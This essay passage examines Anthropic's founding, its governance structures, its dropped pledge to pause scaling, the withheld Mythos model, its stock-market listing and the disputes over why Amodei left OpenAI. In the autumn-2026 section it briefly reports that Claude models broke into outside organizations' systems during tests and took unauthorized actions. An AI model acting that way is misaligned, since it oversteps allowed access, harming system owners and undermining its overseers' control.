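Some people who talked with Amodei in 2022 came away thinking that Anthropic would build the most advanced models for research but sell only models no better than those already on the market. This would have repeated his 2019 plan for OpenAI, which was to build quickly and release slowly. The impression came from private conversations, and Anthropic made no such promise in its published policies. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and presented the largest version as better than GPT-4.

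Amodei now gives a more ambitious reason for selling AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company succeeds and its rivals copy its precautions to attract staff and customers. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He admits that being ahead gives a company the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

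In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that calls in 2023 to slow AI down had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. GPT-3 was weaker still. By this reasoning, holding it back in 2020 would have done little for research on controlling advanced AI, though it might still have reduced misuse or delayed a race. The comparison also fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation that it had held back the first Claude for safety research. Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may think that different arguments apply to one company's release and an industry-wide slowdown.

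### Who could stop a release

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, the company tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release if a model became too dangerous for the existing precautions, and to wait until it had strengthened them.

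A Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy, first Sam McCandlish and then, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. That month's version of the policy required the officer's approval for the training and release decisions it covered, but the board could change the policy.

Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of its directors and have no financial stake in the company. Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, has since joined them, according to Anthropic.

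According to Mowshowitz, the Trust will elect a majority of the board, with a complication over one seat. But the founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company issues. Together with the employees, who have their own votes on certain questions, they can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and calls it a good governance body but not a safety body.

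| Power | Who holds it | What it can stop | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The veto Amodei wanted at OpenAI in 2020 | The safety team, which he led | New products | The board, if he had reported to it |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 policy | A founder | Training or release that breaks the policy | The board, by changing the policy |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake | No release directly, but it elects most directors | Founders and employees together |
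| The founders' special share | The founders as a group | Most proposals that go to a shareholder vote | No other shareholders on ordinary matters, while the share exists |

The veto would have let people who did not run OpenAI's business block its products. Anthropic's founders run its business, and one of them has also held the position meant to restrain it. OpenAI had a similar arrangement after the split, when Mira Murati became responsible for research, products and safety.

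Whether this is inconsistent depends on why Amodei wanted the veto. If he wanted it because he distrusted Altman and Brockman, he didn't need one at a company he led. But his 2019 warning about commercial pressure applied even to honest executives, so anyone who shares it should also want an independent check on Anthropic's founders. The Trust is the closest thing to such a check that the founders built, and they kept the means to overrule it.

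### The end of the pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the pledge. The personal blog Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the pledge's replacement, a set of "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" with goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

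Kaplan defended the change, telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If one careful laboratory stops and the others continue, companies that take fewer precautions will build the most advanced models, and the careful laboratory will have less influence over them.

Competition was also an argument for launching GPT-3, and it is a stronger one now because Anthropic has several rivals of about equal ability. But a company loses the most by pausing when its competitors are close behind, so a pledge to pause that lapses in those conditions gives little protection. Anthropic must have known in 2023 that it would have competitors.

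The rewrite also showed the weakness of a promise that a company makes to itself, because the people bound by it can remove it. By April 2026 OpenAI had also given up its merge-and-assist clause. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, whereas Amodei had found Microsoft's merger veto in a contract.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, less than two months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which defenders can repair but hackers can exploit. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* reports Anthropic's claim that the model had found severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

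Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation took part. Google also took part, although it competes with Anthropic and had little reason to help it exaggerate the model's abilities.

Commentators immediately recalled GPT-2, which many of the same people had withheld seven years earlier. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, wrote that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it was unsure what people might do with it, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos because of what it knew the model could do.

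Project Glasswing's release method most resembles the private beta of GPT-3. Anthropic chose the users, kept the model on servers it could control and covered the first $100 million of costs. After that it planned to charge users five times as much as for Opus, its previous top model. The founders evidently do not object to a restricted commercial release when the restrictions are tight enough and the users have a good reason for access. OpenAI's beta, which admitted companies making search engines, games and chatbots, had no equivalent to Glasswing's participants or purpose.

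Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that he dated the delay from February to June and thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his dates are right, Anthropic began to hold Mythos back in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. The company could hold a model back without a binding rule, but outsiders then had no rule for judging when it should do so again.

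Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sets out the evidence each man listed. Calvin listed $500 billion in deals for computing power, the February rewrite, a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have displaced much state law on AI, and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei listed the Mythos delay, strict filters on biology questions, support for a California safety law, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the US military. Mowshowitz thinks these decisions did cost Anthropic a substantial amount, though he suspects that other considerations left it little choice in several of them.

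### The stock-market listing

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) noted that the public filing came weeks after Amodei called for slower AI development.

The founders included a letter to investors in the prospectus. According to Freedom Bunker, a website that summarized a Wall Street Journal profile of the Amodeis, the letter listed four dangers of the technology Anthropic sells: misuse, loss of control, economic disruption and abuse by authoritarian governments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company's claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company". Companies list risks in a prospectus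 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings alone are not a sign of unusual candor, though few other companies tell investors that their industry's products could threaten humanity.

Other passages describe pressure to keep releasing models. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, drawing on a Reuters report about an earlier draft, says Anthropic considered a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive. Safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and researchers. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of the contracts. A long halt in sales would leave it with little income to pay those bills.

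The Indian Express also reports that safety work received 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. That is far from the 75/25 split between public good and market in Amodei's 2020 memo, though the figures don't measure the same thing. Safety researchers may need less computing power than people who train large models, and Amodei may also count careful training as a public good. Still, Anthropic's revenue and contracts make it hard to describe the company as only a quarter commercial by any measure.

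The founders' special share prevents ordinary shareholders from outvoting them if they decide to delay a profitable model, but it does not protect the company from pressure from lenders, suppliers or customers, or from the founders' own interest in the share price. After the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

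### Slowing down in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic had already begun to slow some of its work when he wrote this. Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. Around the end of August, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The teams had to meet security targets before returning to their old jobs.

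In September Amodei proposed three steps to pace AI development. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits on the speed of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with its rivals. Anthropic promised only the first step on its own. The other two depended on competitors and governments, which was consistent with Kaplan's objection to unilateral pledges.

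On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the state of the art before using it to help develop stronger ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

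Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The blog Tech Trenches was unimpressed because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could verify the new one. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and Anthropic had released new models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so some delay probably occurred.

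In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wanted AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States negotiated with China. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The staff disputes of November 2026

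By then some Anthropic employees were objecting to their leaders' decisions. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

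An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's reply is partly persuasive, because its models had caused harm during internal tests, but it is also an argument against Amodei's plan for GPT-3.

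Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, found the complaints "particularly ironic" for a company whose founders had left OpenAI over its attitude to safety. The cases are similar, but the employees are objecting to much more powerful systems than GPT-3, and Mills does not report anyone accusing Anthropic's leaders of misleading them, as Amodei accused Altman. Few of the employees seem to be leaving. The prospectus gives "regrettable attrition", the loss of employees the company wanted to keep, as 1 percent over the 12 months to September. That figure predates the report, and employees who expected valuable shares from the listing had a strong reason to stay until then.

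### Later conduct and the motives of 2020

One reading is that the founders repeated the commercialization they had left OpenAI to escape. They began with a small laboratory and a model they kept private, released a commercial product after ChatGPT came out, raised far more than OpenAI had taken from Microsoft in 2019, and dropped a safety pledge when keeping it became a competitive disadvantage. On this reading, their objection to selling GPT-3 was either insincere or too weak to hold once they needed money themselves.

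The other reading is that the founders had never objected to commerce itself, but wanted to choose when to release a model, on what terms and under whose leadership. Amodei's 2020 memo already allowed for a commercial side, and the founders have since withheld two models to their own disadvantage. This reading explains more of the early record, but it can be used to excuse almost anything Anthropic does later, since any release can count as careful if the founders are the judges.

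The sale of Claude is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's founders had opposed commercial release in 2020, because either kind of founder might have sold it. Someone who sincerely opposed the API in 2020 could reasonably conclude after ChatGPT that the race had begun and that a laboratory without income would have no influence on it. Suppose, for illustration, that founders who had opposed commercial release in 2020 had a 50 percent chance of selling a model by 2023, and founders who had never opposed it had a 95 percent chance. Someone who began by thinking the two kinds equally likely should then, on learning that the founders sold Claude, raise the probability that they had never opposed commercial release from 50 to about 66 percent.

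Evidence from 2026 is weaker still. The founders now control a public company with thousands of employees and own shares worth billions of dollars, which can change people's views a great deal. Restraint is as hard to interpret as ambition, since withholding Mythos both protected the public and advertised how powerful it was. The 2022 decision is stronger evidence because the founders made it within two years of leaving OpenAI, before ChatGPT and before they had a business to protect. It suggests that at least some of them meant what they said about early release, though it does not establish that those views were why they resigned.

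Outsiders would learn more from a case in which Anthropic's leaders wanted to release a model, its safety staff wanted to stop them, and it was publicly known who prevailed and how. Mills's sources describe that kind of disagreement, but her report does not identify a release that the staff tried to block.

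## How the Amodeis and OpenAI's leaders explain the split

Dario Amodei at first said publicly that he left OpenAI to pursue a research plan. He now says he left because he was working with people he could not trust. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have mostly responded to specific allegations, while some of their colleagues accuse Amodei and his sister Daniela of seeking power in the name of safety.

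### What the siblings said from 2021 to 2025

When Anthropic announced its first funding round on 28 May 2021, it described its goal as research toward "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which it would deploy for people's benefit. In the Financial Times the same day, two people familiar with the split said it had followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Matuschak quotes both texts in *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes. "Direction" could mean products, research priorities or who was in charge, and the two sources may have chosen a vague word on purpose.

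The Amodeis explained their departure on a podcast in March 2022. Daniela said they had wanted to bring a group together for a "focused kind of research bet" on AI that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Dario said they had been betting on "scaling plus safety" inside a larger organization, but came to want one that was devoted to this bet "top to bottom" and made all its strategic decisions with it in mind. Whether to sell a model is a strategic decision, so his account implied that people with other aims had been making such decisions at OpenAI, though he didn't accuse anyone.

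Dario Amodei rejected two common explanations on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024. He said it was false that the founders had left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, although there had been a lot of discussion about how to do it. He also denied that they had left over commercialization, saying that they had built GPT-3 and that he had been involved in commercializing it. He cared about how a company commercialized its models, and whether it was cautious and honest and treated safety as more than a recruiting slogan. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own.

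This is Amodei's most direct public statement about the sale of GPT-3, and it conflicts with some of the reporting. According to Long's summary of Kevin Roose's Atlantic article, Amodei resented the decision to commercialize OpenAI because he thought it betrayed the founding promise to work without needing a financial return. DT Next's *For OpenAI's Altman, Anthropic's Amodei competition getting deeply personal* gives just one reason for his departure, that he thought Altman was commercializing the technology too quickly.

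Amodei had an obvious motive for denying that he left OpenAI because it sold AI. By November 2024 he had been selling Claude for more than a year and a half, and he would have looked foolish saying so. But he also admitted that he had a part in selling GPT-3, which doesn't help him with people who think that sale started a dangerous race. He may have accepted that OpenAI would sell the model and later resented what selling it did to the company.

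His denial about Microsoft is also narrower than it sounds. He had privately complained that the merger veto in Microsoft's contract betrayed most of OpenAI's charter. He could object to the terms, and to how Altman had handled them, without opposing Microsoft's investment itself.

In July 2025, Dario Amodei began to criticize OpenAI's leaders personally, in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who also wrote the profile *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025). Fortune called the interview "candid and emotionally charged". According to The Decoder, Amodei said he had left because he no longer believed OpenAI's leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but the company's leaders made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and release strategy. He said that anyone who works for someone who is "not an honest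 person" is contributing to "something bad".

This fits what he told Fridman, since he could have helped commercialize GPT-3 without controlling the terms. It also means that release was one of several decisions he had to leave to people he distrusted.

Dario Amodei was harsher in private. In early 2026, after Altman announced a deal for classified work with the Defense Department while Anthropic was fighting the same department, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a Slack post. Hagey and Jin report that he wrote of "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". He was angry about a new quarrel, so the post is better evidence of how he sees Altman now than of why he resigned in 2020.

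### The Bloomberg interview of June 2026

Dario Amodei gave his fullest explanation of why he left OpenAI in Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview with Emily Chang released on 17 June 2026. The transcript doesn't support the claim, circulated with reposts of the interview, that safety was not the reason.

He said that companies building powerful technology face difficult questions and that Anthropic itself often doesn't know whether it is making the right decision, so there were "many valid disagreements to be had on safety". The founders had some of these with OpenAI, he said, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic also disagree with him. He said it was very hard to stay because he felt that people were not honest, that their values were not what they claimed, and that he was seeing "disturbing patterns of behavior".

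Amodei said that there were disagreements about safety, but that they were not enough by themselves to cause the split. They may still have been necessary. An engineer who thinks a bridge needs more supports may stay in her job after losing the argument if she trusts her manager to report the test results truthfully, but the same disagreement becomes a reason to resign if she stops trusting him. Amodei's complaint about false values is also partly about safety, because OpenAI claimed to put humanity's interests first.

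He did not name Altman in this answer, referring instead to "someone", "they" and "the company". Bloomberg supplied the name in the title of a three-minute clip, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), which also omits his opening remarks about Anthropic's own uncertain decisions. Bloomberg's documentary, which another channel reposted as Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), cuts the answer further and leaves out the comparison with disagreements at Anthropic. Neither version reverses his meaning, but both make the safety disagreements sound less ordinary than he did. Business Today (2026), by contrast, reported that concerns about safety and governance had led him to found Anthropic.

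Amodei told Chang how he felt about OpenAI's leaders, but he gave no example of dishonesty and nothing else his audience could check. In the published interview, Chang's next question is about a summit in India.

Later in the interview he explained why Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. He said that a company whose business model conflicts with its values ends up either betraying them or becoming irrelevant, and that consumer products tend to encourage "engagement, even addiction". This argument is about which kind of commerce to choose, and it gives little reason to object to the 2020 API. OpenAI sold that API to developers and companies, much as Anthropic now sells Claude, although one of those customers used it for a game.

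Daniela Amodei has said that none of the founders wanted to start a company, a claim that The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* accepts but finds "a little silly in retrospect". McDowell (2026), introducing Daniela's talk at Stanford, writes that leading an AI company was not in her career plan. In Bloomberg's documentary, though, Daniela says that she and Dario "always really wanted to do something big together". That is compatible with not wanting to run a business, but it suggests a motive for founding Anthropic unrelated to Altman. She was evidently more critical in less public settings. Fortune, citing Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, reports that both siblings criticized Altman and OpenAI after they left.

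### What Altman, Brockman and OpenAI reply

According to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), Altman gave "numerous interviews" to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for their New Yorker investigation of him. The table lists the main allegations alongside the replies.

| Allegation | Reply |
|---|---|
| In 2017 OpenAI's leaders planned to sell future AGI to governments | OpenAI says it never considered selling AGI to any country; Brockman says he was not serious |
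| Altman secretly promised that Brockman and Sutskever could remove him | All three confirm a promise; Brockman calls it informal and says Altman insisted on it out of altruism |
| OpenAI's record of Holden Karnofsky's vote on the 2019 restructuring is false | OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining, and points to the minutes |
| Altman denied that Microsoft's contract contained a merger veto | Altman does not remember this |
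| Altman accused the siblings of planning a coup, then denied saying so | Altman says this is not quite how he remembers it and that he accused them of "political behavior" |

OpenAI denies the facts in the two cases where it replies as a company. Altman's own replies are softer. Saying he doesn't remember a conversation doesn't dispute the other person's account, but it isn't an admission either, since most people would struggle to recall the details of a meeting seven years earlier. Altman also had a legal reason to be careful. When the article appeared in April 2026, Elon Musk was suing him and OpenAI, and Sutskever testified in court the following month. A firm statement about 2019 could have hurt Altman if a document later contradicted it.

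These replies are about a fundraising scheme, a private promise, a vote, a contract and an accusation, and all but the accusation date from before the end of 2019. None of them concerns GPT-3 or shows how Altman answered the people who wanted to delay the API.

Altman has also been more generous in public than Amodei. Bloomberg's documentary quotes him as saying of Anthropic, "I mostly trust them as a company." If he meant it, he can hardly think its founders invented their concern for safety. But he risked little by saying it, and it makes Amodei look like the one keeping the feud going. According to Long, people who know both men say they still despise each other.

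### Brockman's explanation

Brockman traces the difference between the two companies to the debate of early 2016, when he wanted to tell the public about AI and Amodei wanted to tell the government first.

This explanation could account for part of the quarrel over GPT-3 without anyone having lied. People who thought the public should know what AI can do would value an API for showing its users, as well as for the income, while people who thought publicity was dangerous would worry that the launch advertised the technology to rivals. Hagey and Jin do not report that Brockman connected the 2016 debate to the API, but he was one of the three executives who announced the API.

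Some of Amodei's actions fit this account less well. His team published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper, from which competitors learned a great deal. He has since become one of the most outspoken people warning the public about AI. When an Anthropic director suggested a campaign about the benefits of AI, such as new drugs, Amodei refused because he thought humanity's survival was at stake. Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones, according to The Information's profile of him.

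Brockman's distinction holds only in a narrower form. Amodei is willing to tell people that AI is dangerous, but he has several times been slow to show them what the newest models can do, as with the first Claude. In 2016, when few people outside the field were worried about AI, he may have been objecting mainly to excitement about it.

### The charge that the siblings sought power

Several people have accused the Amodeis of seeking power, but they do not all mean the same thing. Brockman wrote in 2020 that Daniela abused her power by creating bureaucratic processes. Altman accused both siblings of political behavior. A former colleague told Roose that Dario used the word "safety" to win arguments. Sutskever testified that Dario's conditions for staying were unfair. He is the most persuasive of the four because he has no apparent wish to flatter Altman, but he admitted that he didn't know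 the conditions precisely.

Amodei's demands partly support the charge that he wanted power. He wanted to report to the board and for his team to have a veto over new products. But a veto would only have let the team stop products, which is an odd thing to ask for if power is the only goal. He also gave up control of some of the largest computers in AI for a start-up with no office. If he had only wanted a high position, he could have stayed at OpenAI and waited for Altman to make a mistake.

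Dario Amodei's conduct at Anthropic is just as hard to interpret. Only his chief of staff reports to him and everyone else reports to Daniela, an arrangement he finds "incredibly freeing", according to a June 2026 Fortune headline. He doesn't seem to enjoy managing people. But the 2020 fights were about who decided strategy, and he and the other founders have kept the controlling vote on that.

Roose, who has no stake in either company's story, told CBS News that Amodei's fear of AI is "genuine and sincere" and not a marketing stunt. Roose traces that fear to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard first tried to keep the idea secret and, when that failed, urged the US government to build a bomb before the Nazis did. Amodei considers Szilard a hero and likewise thinks it essential that the right people build powerful AI first.

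If Roose is right, Amodei did not use safety as a pretext, but he could still have wanted power very much. A person who believes that AI might destroy civilization, and that he would handle it better than his boss, has good reason to want his boss's job. The Information reports that Amodei has long feared that Altman would end up controlling the most powerful AI, so he saw the question of who held power at OpenAI as a question about safety. Some Anthropic employees joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's online nickname, which suggests that even some of his own staff find his view of Altman excessive.

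### Four investigations

Four sets of reporters have investigated the split in depth. The last, Kevin Roose, published his book *The AGI Chronicles* on 6 October 2026, according to the publisher's listing on NetGalley (*The AGI Chronicles*, 2026), or on 8 October, according to Znews. He discussed it on public radio in November, in Here & Now's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026).

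| Investigators | Main people interviewed | Notable material | What they stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao, book, 2025 | More than 90 current and former OpenAI employees | Her interviews at OpenAI in 2019 | Beliefs about AI safety and conflict with Altman |
| Hagey and Jin, The Wall Street Journal, March 2026 | Current and former staff of both companies, people close to the leaders | Altman's 2019 email about Amodei's promotion | Safety, together with power and credit |
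| Farrow and Marantz, The New Yorker, April 2026 | Altman, Brockman, Clark, Hedley and others | Amodei's notes and Sutskever's memos | Altman's honesty |
| Roose, The Atlantic and book, September and October 2026 | More than 150 people | Internal emails and chats | Trust that wore away from 2017 on |

The investigators asked different questions, which explains much of the variation in the last column. Farrow and Marantz wanted to know whether Altman could be trusted, and the departure of Amodei's group was one episode in their long article about him. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the host says they see his brief removal in 2023 as a key to understanding him. They were also working from documents by two of his critics, so they were bound to write a great deal about honesty. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of their article, describes about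 seventy pages of memos by Sutskever, in which the first item on a list of Altman's habits is "Lying".

Still, they used the documents carefully, printing Altman's objections and concluding that there was no single decisive proof. Tech Brew interprets the article as making the case that OpenAI systematically abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew. That case depends partly on events after 2020, so it is only limited evidence of why people left that year.

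Hagey and Jin wrote about a feud between two chief executives, and they reported more slights and office quarrels than anyone else. According to The Decoder's summary, they found plenty of evidence that safety mattered, but also a personal conflict that ran deeper than ideology, above all between Amodei and Brockman. Their article is the best source on rank and credit, but it doesn't discuss the release of GPT-3, the Microsoft contract or a veto over products, so it is a poor guide to how much these mattered.

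Hao writes that the kind of AI safety promoted by effective altruists "had played a critical role in The Divorce", meaning the split. Unlike the others, she talked to Amodei and his colleagues in 2019, while they still worked together, so the later rivalry could not have influenced what they told her then about their plans. But her account of the API dispute comes from memories people shared with her years afterward.

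Roose has the widest range of sources. His publisher, in Porchlight Books' *The Agi Chronicles*, describes them as insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The people at DeepMind could tell him about the race, but most of them can't have seen the quarrels at OpenAI. Roose states on his website that all conversations for the book are unattributed by default. This probably persuaded people to talk who would otherwise have refused, but it also means readers can't tell whether a damaging story about Altman came from a neutral engineer or from an Anthropic founder with billions of dollars in shares.

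Amodei's emails may turn out to be his most valuable contribution. He sent his December 2017 protest against the "countries plan" to Brockman and Sutskever, the two men he was criticizing. If he had misrepresented what he wrote, they could produce any copies they had kept, a safeguard that a private note lacks.

The group that left was small, and some of the same people probably spoke to several reporters, so the four investigations can't be counted as independent confirmations. For example, Farrow and Marantz report that Amodei felt deceived about Microsoft, and so does Roose, but Amodei's own record may be the source for both stories.

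### How far to trust the witnesses

The first public explanations were bland partly because the two sides had promised not to disparage each other. Amodei's accusations since 2025 suggest that the promise has expired or that he no longer feels bound by it. Anthropic's own agreements may also have kept some former employees from saying whether the founders tell the same story in private. Gwern's *'Anthropic' directory* lists a 2024 exchange about the agreements' lifetime confidentiality and non-disparagement terms between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and the Anthropic founder Sam McCandlish.

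By the time Amodei spoke freely, his account that he left OpenAI because its leaders could not be trusted had also become a good sales argument for Anthropic. He told Bloomberg that business customers care a lot about trust. Hagey and Jin report that people at Anthropic describe its brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has compared OpenAI to tobacco companies.

Anthropic had also filed confidentially for its stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, 16 days before the Bloomberg interview was published. In October, according to a Fortune headline, the company named Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors. A chief executive in that position would rather say that he left on principle than that he had wanted Brockman out of the way. OpenAI was preparing a listing too, and its leaders had an interest in portraying him as an ambitious colleague who was unwilling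 to share control.

Amodei gave long interviews to Fridman, Kantrowitz and Chang, but declined one for a New York Times profile based on conversations with his classmates, teachers, friends and colleagues, according to APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026). People who had worked with him described him as energetic and extremely stubborn, and said he sometimes withdrew to the office library after an argument and watched YouTube videos to calm down. The profile suggests that his colleagues remember the quarrels as more heated than he makes them sound in interviews.

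Later events may also have changed people's memories. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, partly over his honesty, earlier disputes naturally looked like early signs of the same problem. Fortune reported that Murati told staff that year she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. She had been on the other side from the Amodeis in 2020, so her doubts give some support to their opinion of him. But her doubts don't establish that Amodei resigned in 2020 because of distrust rather than because of the API or Brockman.

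Amodei probably already distrusted Altman in 2020. According to Roose, he was keeping a record of suspected deceptions well before he left. The distrust was mutual, as Altman admits accusing the siblings of political behavior while they were still colleagues. After 2022, Amodei therefore probably just became more willing to say what he already believed about Altman. It is much less certain that he would have ranked his reasons in the same order in 2020.

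Dario Amodei's notes are the best evidence for his side and also the most one-sided. He chose what to write down, and someone collecting examples of deception will tend to notice them and leave out the days when his boss kept his word. The notes gain some credibility from recording that Daniela "lost it" when Altman accused her, which a flattering account would probably have omitted. Altman also does not dispute that the confrontation took place. No comparable notes by Altman or Brockman have appeared, so outsiders know far more about what Amodei thought of them each week than about what they thought of him.
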